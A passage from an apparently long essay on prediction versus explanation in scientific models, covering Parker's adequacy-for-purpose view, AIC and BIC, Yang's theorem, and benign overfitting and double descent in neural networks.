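Deep Patient predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly. Its builders suspected that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests was of little use for prediction. The model therefore seems to rely on doctors' decisions as well as on disease. The third network, given five photographs of each person, correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time. Its builders took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

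In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) partly support Sullivan's position. They point out that research on a network's inner workings interprets the model, not the world, and that networks trained on planetary orbits can predict those orbits without having learned Newton's mechanics. Studying the inner workings of such a network would show how it makes its predictions but would not explain the orbits.

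Others think that opacity matters. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* denies that language models are theories in the strict sense, because their mechanisms are largely unintelligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly doubts that the hidden laws supposedly behind everyday explanations could help people who do not know of them to understand anything. A network might likewise encode the right causes in a form that nobody can read.

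Opacity also makes link uncertainty harder to reduce. Researchers can hardly check whether a model depends on the real causes until they know what it depends on. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She thinks that indirect methods, such as maps of the parts of an image that most affect the output, usually reveal enough, and she accepts that a model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs. Her three cases show that equally opaque models can differ greatly in what they explain, but they don't show that opacity is harmless, since the most successful of the three could rely on a large body of existing medical knowledge.

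### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Researchers sometimes take an explanation directly from a model they built to predict. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) calls this a fallacy when they ignore the trade-offs between prediction and explanation. Earlier, Shmueli stressed that a biased model can predict better than a correct one, and Breiman found that equally accurate models can differ in which variables they identify as important.

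One of his cases is a study by Luo and colleagues (2019), who trained a classifier to tell men from women by the shape of the cerebral cortex. It was right 97% of the time. They then mapped the features it relied on most and reported that the main difference between the sexes lay in the frontal and limbic lobes. But their method assumed that only a few features matter, so it tended to produce a short list even if the real differences were more widespread. If two regions differ between the sexes to the same degree and vary together, such a classifier may keep one and drop the other.

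The fallacy can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In 2021 Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five classifiers on the same brain data. The classifiers were about equally accurate but relied on different regions, which the researchers took as evidence against distinct male and female types of brain. Del Giudice replies that such disagreement is common even when the phenomenon is perfectly stable. He argues that these models support neither conclusion, not that either is false. He recommends fitting separate models for prediction and description, comparing many accurate models instead of trusting one, and reasoning explicitly about causes, because no measure of a variable's importance for prediction can show that the variable is a cause.

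### Bishop and Trout's case for reliable prediction

Bishop and Trout (2002) argue in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* that philosophers have put too much trust in understanding. Their evidence is the record of simple prediction rules. In 1954 Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared such rules with human experts who had the same information. He later counted about 140 such studies, and hardly half a dozen showed even a weak advantage for the experts. One rule predicts the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux from the wine's age and the weather in the year it was made, and it accounts for 83% of the variance in those prices.

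In many social problems, no rule predicts very well and the available cues overlap. In these cases, giving every cue the same weight works about as well as calculating the best weights. Such a rule can be useful even though its weights don't show how strongly each factor acts.

Bishop and Trout object that theories of explanation rely on a sense of understanding, which is a poor guide to knowledge. In one experiment, when people put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Interviews give employers and admissions officers a feeling of insight into applicants, but make their predictions less accurate. Bishop and Trout conclude that a method's track record should count for more than its users' sense of understanding.

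This is a good argument against treating the feeling of understanding as evidence. It doesn't count against Woodward's account, which requires an explanation to be right about what would happen under an intervention, regardless of how anyone feels. The barometer predicts storms very well, but relying on it would still mislead someone who tried to stop a storm by turning the dial.

Knowing why a rule works should also help people recognise when it will fail. Suppose a formula accurately predicts how often a man goes to the cinema each week. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Bishop and Trout accept this, but report that experts who are free to override a rule see far more exceptions than there are, and are less accurate than the rule alone.

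## The view that a good model is one that serves its purpose

A sailor can rely on the rule "expect a storm when the barometer reads low", but it would be useless to someone trying to prevent a storm, so whether the rule is good seems to depend on what a person wants to do with it. Some philosophers and scientists think every model should be judged this way, by how well it serves its purpose. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, calls this standard "fitness for purpose". She contrasts it with accurate and comprehensive representation, and with similarity to the target in the relevant respects.

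### Adequacy for a purpose

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, calls a model adequate in a single case if using it achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if such uses are very likely to achieve the purpose. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center need the second kind of adequacy from a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Their purpose might be to predict whether the water at certain places on the coast will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. The model is adequate if forecasters who follow their usual procedure in normal working conditions would almost always get this right.

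This depends on more than how well the model represents the sea. A simplification may be harmless when the forecasters know the starting conditions precisely, but may magnify the errors when they have to estimate those conditions. The model's speed can matter too. When Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues compared water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100, they needed a model that could run through many policies and possible climates within a few years, and a more detailed one might have been too slow.

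Parker's standard also changes how an evaluator should treat errors. Two large errors may cancel, so a model with one poor component can still be adequate for a forecast. An evaluator who cares about the forecast therefore has to know what the other components do before marking one down, while an evaluator who cares only about accurate representation can judge each component separately.

### Box and Levins

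In the 1970s the statistician George Box remarked that all models are wrong but some are useful. If he was right, scientists should ask whether a model's errors matter for the use they have in mind, rather than whether the model is true. Some errors are deliberate. A modeller may leave out a process known to be at work in order to find out how much it contributes.

The ecologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that biologists cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. They can give up generality to describe one system in detail and predict it precisely. They can give up realism and write simple equations that apply widely and give exact results. Or they can give up precision and make qualitative predictions from realistic, general assumptions. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins favoured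 this last strategy and, like Box, regarded models as necessarily false.

The predator and prey equations of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, from the 1920s, are an example of sacrificing realism. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = cVP − mP

The equations ignore crowding, age and delays. The average numbers over a cycle are m/c for the prey and r/a for the predators. Fishing that removes a fraction f of each species per unit of time replaces r with r − f and m with m + f, so moderate fishing raises the average number of prey and lowers that of predators. Volterra used this result to explain why predators made up a larger share of the catch in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. The equations are good for showing why the balance shifts in that direction, but a fishery manager could not use them to set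 next year's quota.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, denied that the trade-off is necessary, because the three properties do not always vary independently. For example, adding a term for crowding to the equation for exponential growth, dN/dt = rN, gives dN/dt = rN − cN². The new equation is more realistic, includes the old one as the case c = 0, and still gives exact numbers. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends Levins by treating the trade-off as pragmatic, a result of the complexity of living systems and the limitations of the people who study them. Levins himself later wrote that he had described tendencies among model builders and had not meant to classify models. More recent work, such as *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, also finds that the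 best way to handle a trade-off depends on the context.

Orzack and Sober's point holds for equations whose parameters are known. But a biologist who adds the crowding term also has to estimate c, and with few data the estimate may be so poor that the forecasts get worse. The case for judging models by their purpose is strongest here, because it follows from the mathematics of estimation rather than from the habits of ecologists.

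### Two models of one mean

Suppose 25 observations come from a source with a mean μ of 0.1 and a standard deviation σ of 1. An analyst who doesn't know the mean wants to predict the next observation. One model is true and has a free parameter for the mean, which the analyst sets to the average of the 25 observations. The other model is false because it fixes the mean at zero.

The noise in the new observation adds σ² = 1 to the expected squared error of both models. The true model also has the variance of its estimate, σ²/n = 1/25, for a total of 1.04. The false model instead has its squared bias, μ² = 0.01, for a total of 1.01. The false model predicts better whenever the absolute value of the mean is less than σ/√n, which here is 0.2.

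| Observations | True model, mean estimated | False model, mean set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 1.0025 | 1.01 |

With 25 observations, a forecaster should therefore use the false model. A researcher who wants to know whether the mean differs from zero cannot use it, as with the small slope in the five-point example.

A compromise between the two models can predict better than either. Forecasting with 0.2 times the sample average gives an expected squared error of 1.008. The best multiplier, μ²/(μ² + σ²/n), depends on the unknown mean, so the analyst has to guess or estimate it. Ridge regression applies the same idea by penalising large coefficients.

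The conflict between truth and prediction lessens as data accumulate. The true model predicts worse than the other model below 100 observations, equally well at 100, and better above that.

### When to leave out a real cause

Shmueli gives the general condition for linear regression. Suppose that a correct model includes q predictors that an analyst is thinking of leaving out. Let dᵢ be their joint contribution to the outcome in case i, minus whatever part of it the remaining predictors can reproduce. Averaged over the inputs in the data, the smaller model predicts better if

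qσ² > Σ dᵢ²

In the example with one mean, the left side is 1 and the right side is 25 × 0.01, or 0.25. The inequality favours leaving out a real cause when the data are noisy or the sample is small, and when the cause has a small effect, varies little or is highly correlated with predictors that remain in the model.

The effect of correlation is the least obvious of these. Suppose that σ is 1 again and that a predictor with a standard deviation of 1 has a true coefficient of 0.3. In 25 cases its squared contributions add up to about 2.25, which is more than 1, so the analyst should keep it. But if it has a correlation of 0.8 with another predictor in the model, the other predictor can reproduce 64% of this sum. Only 0.81 is left, which is less than 1, so dropping the first predictor improves the forecasts even though it is a cause.

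Shmueli argues more broadly that the aim affects every stage of the work. One of her examples is research on the final prices of online auctions. David Lucking-Reiley and colleagues used 461 eBay coin auctions to find out what determines the price, while other researchers have built models to forecast it.

| Decision | To explain the price | To forecast the price |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | Leave it out, because it depends on the bidders' own choices | Use the number so far, if the auction has started |
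| Method | Regression with coefficients that correspond to a theory | Any accurate method, including neural networks and nearest neighbours |
| Variables with no significant effect | Keep them if the theory includes them | Drop them if that improves the forecasts |
| Main check | Fit to the sample, and whether the effects persist in other versions of the model | Error on held-out auctions |

A forecaster can use only what is known when the forecast is due. The barrel's characteristics may help to explain why a wine is good, but they cannot help predict its quality while the grapes are still on the vine. But a forecaster can use information that explains nothing. In the contest Netflix held from 2006 to 2009 to improve its predictions of film ratings, one successful team found it useful to know which films a customer had chosen to rate, regardless of the ratings. Adding facts about actors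 and directors did not improve the team's best models, although the team believed that such facts explained some of the customers' behaviour.

Shmueli treats explanatory and predictive power as two dimensions, and most models have some of each. She recommends that researchers choose their main goal in advance but report how well the model does on both.

### AIC and BIC

The analyst with 25 observations does not know whether the true mean is above or below 0.2, so she needs a rule for choosing between the two models. The best-known rules are Akaike's criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. For a model with k adjustable parameters and a maximised likelihood L on n observations, they are

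AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

The logarithms are natural, and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. AIC estimates predictive accuracy, while BIC approximates −2 times the logarithm of the model's probability given the data, apart from a term that is the same for every model, if all the models were equally probable beforehand. BIC penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more observations. A simple two-part code in the minimum description length method leads to the same formula as BIC, because stating each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits.

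When σ is known to be 1, estimating the mean instead of fixing it at zero lowers −2 log L by n times the square of the sample average. AIC therefore selects the model with the free mean if the sample average is more than √(2/n) from zero, and BIC if it is more than √(log n/n) from zero. With 25 observations, these thresholds are 0.28 and 0.36.

BIC is consistent, which means that if the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the data accumulate. (If several candidates are true because one contains another, "the true model" means the smallest.) AIC is not consistent. If the mean is zero, AIC selects the larger model 16% of the time, however many observations there are. Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, simulated data from a cubic curve with noise and used each criterion to choose among polynomials of degree one to five. With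 50 observations, AIC selected the cubic in 76% of 1,000 runs and BIC in 93%. With 1,000 observations, the figures were 78% and 99%.

AIC has the advantage over BIC when none of the candidates is true but larger ones come ever closer to the truth, as when polynomials approximate y = eˣ. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, explain that AIC is then efficient, meaning that the error of the model it selects, apart from unavoidable noise, approaches that of the best candidate. BIC is not efficient here. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models from which BIC almost certainly chooses the smaller in large samples, although the larger predicts better.

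Still, AIC is not always better for prediction, nor BIC for finding the true model. In the example with a mean of 0.1, an analyst who selects the model with AIC has an expected squared prediction error of 1.031, compared with 1.025 for one who uses BIC. BIC does better because it selects the false model more often. With a mean of 0.4, AIC does better, with an error of 1.066 compared with 1.087 for BIC.

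A criterion cannot find the true model if, as Box's remark implies, none of the candidates is true. Zhang and colleagues reply that the theory of consistency can still be a useful guide when one candidate is close enough to the truth for the amount of data available.

### Yang's theorem

Statisticians wanted a criterion with the strengths of both AIC and BIC. AIC has an optimal worst-case rate, meaning that its largest expected error falls as fast with sample size as that of the best possible method. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent criterion can also have this rate.

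The theorem concerns regression with normally distributed noise. According to Song's restatement, it requires three things of the candidates:

- One linear model contains another.
- The larger model has a component that the smaller one cannot reproduce, and the average square of this component over the observed inputs stays between two positive limits as the sample grows.
- Some function in the smaller model belongs to no other candidate, except those that contain the whole smaller model.

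These conditions are easy to meet; a finite list of polynomials can do so. With a fixed number of parameters, the best worst-case error falls in proportion to 1/n. Yang proved that for any consistent criterion, n times the worst-case error grows without limit.

The example with one mean shows why. Both criteria estimate the mean only if the sample average is more than some number c of standard errors from zero. A consistent criterion must make false alarms ever rarer as n grows, so its c must increase without limit. Suppose the true mean is c/2 standard errors from zero. In a large sample, the average will seldom reach the threshold, so the criterion will usually set the mean to zero, giving a squared error of c²/(4n). Always estimating the mean would give an error of 1/n. The ratio of these errors is c²/4, which grows without limit as c increases. For AIC, c is always √2, which limits the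 worst-case error but lets false alarms continue.

The worst-case error in the table is the largest expected squared error in the analyst's value for the mean, as a multiple of the error from always estimating the mean.

| Observations | False alarms, AIC | False alarms, BIC | Worst-case error, AIC | Worst-case error, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 7% | 1.65 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 16% | 3% | 1.65 | 2.82 |
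| 10,000 | 16% | 0.2% | 1.65 | 5.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.02% | 1.65 | 7.71 |

Averaging the models, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one does not avoid the problem. Yang (2008), in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, also showed that if the probability of a false alarm falls to q, the worst-case error is at least of the order of −log q/n, so greater reliability raises this lower bound. Similar results hold outside regression. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (2014) extends Yang's argument to exponential families, a broad class of distributions, and *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a version for choosing the number of component distributions in a mixture.

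Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, accept the theorem but consider the cases behind it pathological. In Yang's proof, the true mean shrinks as the sample grows, slowly enough for some other test to detect it almost every time, but it always stays below the criterion's threshold. If statisticians disregard such sequences, a consistent criterion can also achieve the optimal rate. Casella and Consonni are right that no fixed mean causes trouble forever, because BIC will detect any nonzero mean once there are enough data. But an analyst has one sample of one size, and the worst mean for that size may look ordinary. With 100 observations it is about 0.23, or 2.3 standard errors. A better reason not to worry is that the absolute increase in error becomes tiny as the sample grows. With 10,000 observations, BIC's worst case raises the expected squared prediction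 error from 1.0001 to 1.0005.

The theorem also leaves other combinations open. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) stresses that efficiency concerns one fixed source of data, while the worst-case rate allows a different source at every sample size. Zhang and colleagues describe a "bridge criterion" that is consistent when a candidate model is true and efficient whether or not any candidate is true. Its penalty rises steeply for the first few parameters and more gently after that, so it acts like BIC when a small model is enough and like AIC when a large one is needed. An analyst who wants good performance for a fixed source can therefore have much of both consistency and efficiency, but one who wants a guarantee against the worst case has to choose between that guarantee and consistency.

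### Does this make "good" too cheap?

Critics may object that if a model only has to serve a purpose, no model seems bad, because every model is good for something. The quartic is perfect for reproducing the five readings it passes through, and a horoscope may be excellent for pleasing a client.

Parker's definitions provide an answer, because whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose is a matter of fact. The quartic is adequate for reproducing the five readings but not for predicting the reading at x = 5. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) gives an example from biochemistry, where a curve can correctly predict how much of a substance will be bound to its target at equilibrium while leaving the speed of binding unknown. The equilibrium depends only on the ratio of the rates of unbinding and binding, so making both rates a hundred times faster leaves the curve unchanged. The curve is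 therefore adequate for calculating how much will eventually bind but not for deciding how long to wait.

Climate scientists have judged models this way. Some of the models in CMIP6, a large international comparison of climate models, simulated more warming than other evidence suggested was likely. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that scientists then gave some models less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. On this approach, a model that is inadequate for one purpose may still be adequate for another.

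This view works only if the purpose is definite. A modeller who sees what a model can do and then declares that to be the aim will always succeed, so Shmueli's advice to choose the goal in advance is essential to the view. The purpose must also be specific enough that a model can fail to meet it. "Forecast the surge" is too vague, so the modeller might instead aim to predict correctly, at least nine times in ten, whether the water will pass two metres.

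Adequacy can also be hard to establish. Nobody can test directly whether a model correctly projects the climate under several paths of future emissions, because at most one of them will happen. Scientists have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's record on the past climate and what they know about how it works. The philosopher Joel Katzav concluded that they should ask instead whether climate models reveal real possibilities. Parker replied that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose, and that a model's adequacy for it is easier to show. Accurate representation can be a purpose too, so her view still allows scientists to seek it.

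Her definitions do not say which purposes are worth pursuing, so a model may be fully adequate for helping a company to mislead its customers. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment should be able to take in practical and social goals, and they count it as an advantage that adequacy for purpose gives those goals a definite place. This seems right as long as we use values to help decide what a model should do, and not to judge whether it does it.

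A harder problem arises when the people who produce something do not know how others will use it. Alisa Bokulich and Parker had argued that scientists should judge processed data, like theoretical models, by their adequacy for particular purposes. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) discusses data on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the human gut, and objects that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when one group generates them and another uses them. The first group cannot check the data against purposes that nobody has thought of yet, so it will presumably have to aim for more general merits, such as accuracy and a clear record of how it processed the data.

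## Does a perfect fit to the training data count against a model?

The quartic passes through all five readings but misses by 7.2 at x = 5. Statisticians used to expect this of any exact fit to noisy data. A standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Analysts therefore kept their model classes small or used regularisers, such as the penalty in ridge regression, which discourage a flexible model from following every detail of the data.

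Large neural networks often defy this expectation, even when they have more parameters than training cases.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random one, so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. Several standard networks trained with the usual settings still fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

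| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels, with regularisers | Test accuracy, true labels, without | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

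On the true labels, all three networks had a training accuracy of at least 99.9%, with or without regularisers. Inception and the perceptron have about the same number of parameters, but without regularisers Inception was right on 86% of new images and the perceptron on 52%. Guessing would be right on 10%. An analyst could not have told which of the two was better from their fit to the training data or their number of parameters.

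The results were similar on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels. With the true labels, switching off all the regularisers lowered its test accuracy from 78% to 60%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers help but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason networks generalise. The 18-point loss is large, but regularisers cannot explain the 60% accuracy that the network reached without them.

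Zhang et al. (2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of the labels randomised. The networks fitted the training set exactly every time, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so they had still learned from the correct labels while fitting the random ones.

### Why bounds on the generalisation gap fail

A class that can fit random labels on the whole training set has too much capacity for uniform convergence to give a useful guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it does not help to consider only the functions that training can reach. If those functions formed a low-capacity class, training error would be close to true risk for every one of them. But the networks trained on random labels had a training error close to zero and a true risk of about 90%.

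Noisy labels create a further obstacle. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random, in new cases as well as old ones. Even the best possible model then disagrees with 10% of new labels. A model that fits its training labels exactly has a training error of zero, so

R(h) − R̂(h) = R(h) ≥ 0.10

No valid bound on the gap between training error and true risk can fall below 10% here, however many training cases there are, whereas under uniform convergence the gap would shrink towards zero. Sterkenburg and his co-authors call such bounds vacuous, which is slightly too strong, since a bound of 12% would be very informative. But nobody can derive that bound by showing that training error is close to true risk, because in this case the two are not close.

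Training error also does not distinguish good exact fits from mediocre ones. The nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 copies the label of the closest training case, so its training error is zero. With two classes, plenty of data and 10% of labels wrong at random, the copied label disagrees with a new case's label when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

### Double descent

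Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured how test error changes as models grow past the size at which they can fit every training case. In one experiment they computed N random features of each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits and fitted a coefficient to each feature by least squares. As N increased, the test error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit every training label and the classifier was useless. With more features the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum.

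They found a similar curve for networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters (4,000 images times ten outputs), or roughly 50 hidden units.

This double descent was not a new discovery, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989. It also does not always occur. In most of the experiments in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), test error fell without a peak as the networks grew, and the peak appeared when the researchers added noise to the training labels. Belkin and colleagues note that the peak is easy to miss because it is narrow and because practitioners usually stop training before the fit becomes exact.

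In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) fitted polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. Degree 5 worked well, degree 20 oscillated wildly between the points, and degree 50 did better than degree 20. They suggest that an analyst could skip the search for the best degree and choose a very high one. But doing better than degree 20 doesn't show that degree 50 is as good as degree 5.

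Every model beyond the peak fits the training data exactly, so fit cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and his co-authors attribute the improvement to the larger class containing more exact fits, some of them smoother. They fitted ten points exactly with 40 random features and again with 4,000. The norm of the coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares), adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000. The curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

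### How an exact fit can predict well

The mechanism is easiest to follow in linear regression with more features than data. Suppose the only training case has features 2 and 1 and an outcome of 5. Any coefficients a and b with 2a + b = 5 fit it exactly, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (2, 1). Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from initial coefficients and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here that direction is always a multiple of (2, 1), so if training starts from (0, 0), it ends at (2, 1). This is the exact fit with the smallest norm, 2.24.

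The same holds for any number of cases. Starting from zero, gradient descent always produces a coefficient vector w that is a weighted sum of the training cases' feature vectors. Any other exact fit has the form w + v, where v adds nothing to the output on any training case. This means that v is at right angles to every feature vector, and therefore to w, so

‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

Every other exact fit therefore has a larger norm.

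To see how such a fit can predict well, return to the five readings. Suppose the experimenter also records 10,000 irrelevant measurements with each reading, all random and independent, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. The model now has a constant, a slope and 10,000 further coefficients. Its smallest-norm exact fit is approximately

output = 0.06 + 0.98x + a correction based on the irrelevant measurements

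At the five readings, the corrections are 0.14, −0.34, 0.28, −0.20 and 0.12, which are exactly the line's residuals. For a new case, the irrelevant measurements are a new random set, nearly at right angles to the earlier ones, so the correction is typically about 0.005. The output at x = 5 is therefore about 4.96, compared with 12.2 for the quartic.

Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin found the same division when they analysed linear regression and simple networks. The fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which predicts, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. Random forests can behave similarly. Curth describes forests that act like the nearest-neighbour method with k = 1 on training cases but average over several neighbours at new inputs.

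Researchers often call this "benign overfitting". Curth objects that overfitting is harmful by definition, and prefers "benign interpolation".

### When the noise is harmless and when it is ruinous

The exact fit to the five readings worked because there were far more irrelevant measurements than readings, and those measurements were tiny compared with x. The next table shows what happens when all the features are the same size. There are 100 training cases. The features are independent and normally distributed, and the first 50 affect the outcome. The last column gives the squared bias as a share of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

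| Features in the model | Error caused by noise | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0σ² | 0% |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0% |
| 110 | 11σ² | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0σ² | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ² | 99% |

With close to 100 features, the noise badly damages the model's predictions, because the model can fit it only with very large coefficients. With 10,000 features, the noise does almost no harm, but the model loses nearly all of the signal, because the smallest-norm fit spreads the signal over thousands of irrelevant features. An exact fit is harmless when a few strong features carry the signal and a very large number of weak ones absorb the noise. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) report in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that researchers have proved near-optimal accuracy for linear regression under precise conditions of this kind.

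Lavie and his co-authors also describe a middle case, "tempered" overfitting, in which the model is roughly right everywhere but the noise clearly makes it worse. The nearest-neighbour method, with its 18% error, is an example.

These conditions depend on the units used to record the features. In ordinary least squares with fewer features than cases, changing the units does not change the predictions. But if the experimenter had recorded the same irrelevant measurements as numbers 1,000 times larger, the smallest-norm fit to the five readings would give a value close to 0 at x = 5. Lavie and colleagues found the same contrast with polynomials. Rescaling the high-degree terms had no effect below the peak but changed the test error above it.

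Exact fits also remain harmful when training inputs recur. Curth gives coarse records as one example and research on cause and effect as another. In that research, analysts sometimes use machine learning to estimate an intermediate quantity and then evaluate the estimate at the cases they trained on. They usually avoid the problem by training on one part of the sample and evaluating on another, and Curth advises them to keep doing so.

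### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that for several methods the second descent results from a poor measure of complexity. In one example, Belkin and colleagues had given a single decision tree more and more leaves until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves with the number of trees fixed gave the familiar U-shaped error curve, or one that fell and levelled off, while adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered the error. Double descent appeared only when they joined the two curves, and they could move the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

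In linear regression, the change is less obvious. Beyond the peak, the smallest-norm fit is equivalent to an ordinary least-squares fit with n coefficients, one for each of n combinations of the original features. Adding features improves these combinations but does not increase the number of fitted coefficients.

Curth and colleagues therefore replaced the number of parameters with an effective number. For all these methods, the output at an input x is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. The effective number of parameters at x is

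n Σ sᵢ(x)²

For the nearest-neighbour method, the effective number is n/k. At a training input, every exact fit gives that input's own outcome a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so the effective number is n. At new inputs, exact fits can have very different effective numbers. In the five-point example, the quartic has an effective number of 1,255 at x = 5, while the exact fit that uses the irrelevant measurements has about 5.3. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the average effective number over new inputs, the second descent disappeared and the curves were U-shaped again.

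This explains the peak well, but it does not justify the old warning against exact fits, because some models with low effective numbers fit their training data exactly. The measure is also closely tied to the error it is meant to explain, because for fixed weights, multiplying it by σ²/n gives the variance of the output. An analyst can calculate it only after training, so it provides no guarantee in advance. Curth and colleagues left deep networks out of their study, but Curth reports that later work found low effective numbers at new inputs in networks that interpolate benignly.

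### Wilson's case for the older theory

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. He recommends a very flexible model class with a "soft inductive bias", which favours simple functions without excluding complicated ones. His simplest example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the fit is close to a line, but the same model can also fit pure noise. In his tests on three problems, a penalised degree-15 polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, whatever the sample size. He also reproduced Zhang and colleagues' results for partly random labels with a Gaussian process, an older method that favours smooth functions.

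The theory he has in mind is a bound that takes account of how simple the chosen model is. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If P(h) is 2^−L(h), where L(h) is the model's length in bits, shorter models have smaller margins. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a margin of ten percentage points requires a model of at most about 1,440 bits. A model that reproduced 50,000 random labels from ten classes would need about 166,000 bits. Its margin would exceed 100 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Bounds based only on the capacity of the model class cannot distinguish these two cases. Wilson cites a more refined bound of this type that guarantees an error of at most 16.6%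 on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

So Wilson is right that older theory can explain why some very large models generalise well, but it does less well when the labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, a model that fits them all has to encode which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per training case. The bound above then cannot fall below about 40%, however large the sample. A sharper version for models with zero training error lowers this limit to 28%. Even the nearest-neighbour method has a lower error rate than that, at 18%, and some models that fit the training data exactly come close to 10%.

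### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues think explanations like Wilson's and Belkin's rely too much on the word "simple". The classical theorems are about whole model classes, whereas the newer explanations start with a property of an individual function, such as a small norm or a short description, and call it simplicity. Preferring such functions then looks like applying Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting these properties to generalisation.

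They argue that Wilson's bound, which may seem to be such a theorem, gives a tight guarantee only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the analyst's chosen code, and that this is an assumption about the problem. The analyst could instead assign short codes to intricate functions, and the bound would be just as valid.

Norms have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues solved for the smallest-norm fit to a set of handwritten digits, its norm was about 220 and its test error 1.2%. After they processed the images with wavelets, which pick out local patterns, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. The result shows that an analyst cannot use the norm to choose features. It does not refute a preference for small norms among fits that use the same features, since the two norms here refer to different features.

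Wilson and Sterkenburg's group partly answer different questions. The bound can show that a particular trained network will probably do well on new cases from the same source. It does not explain why networks with short descriptions can accurately classify photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Three ways to close the gap

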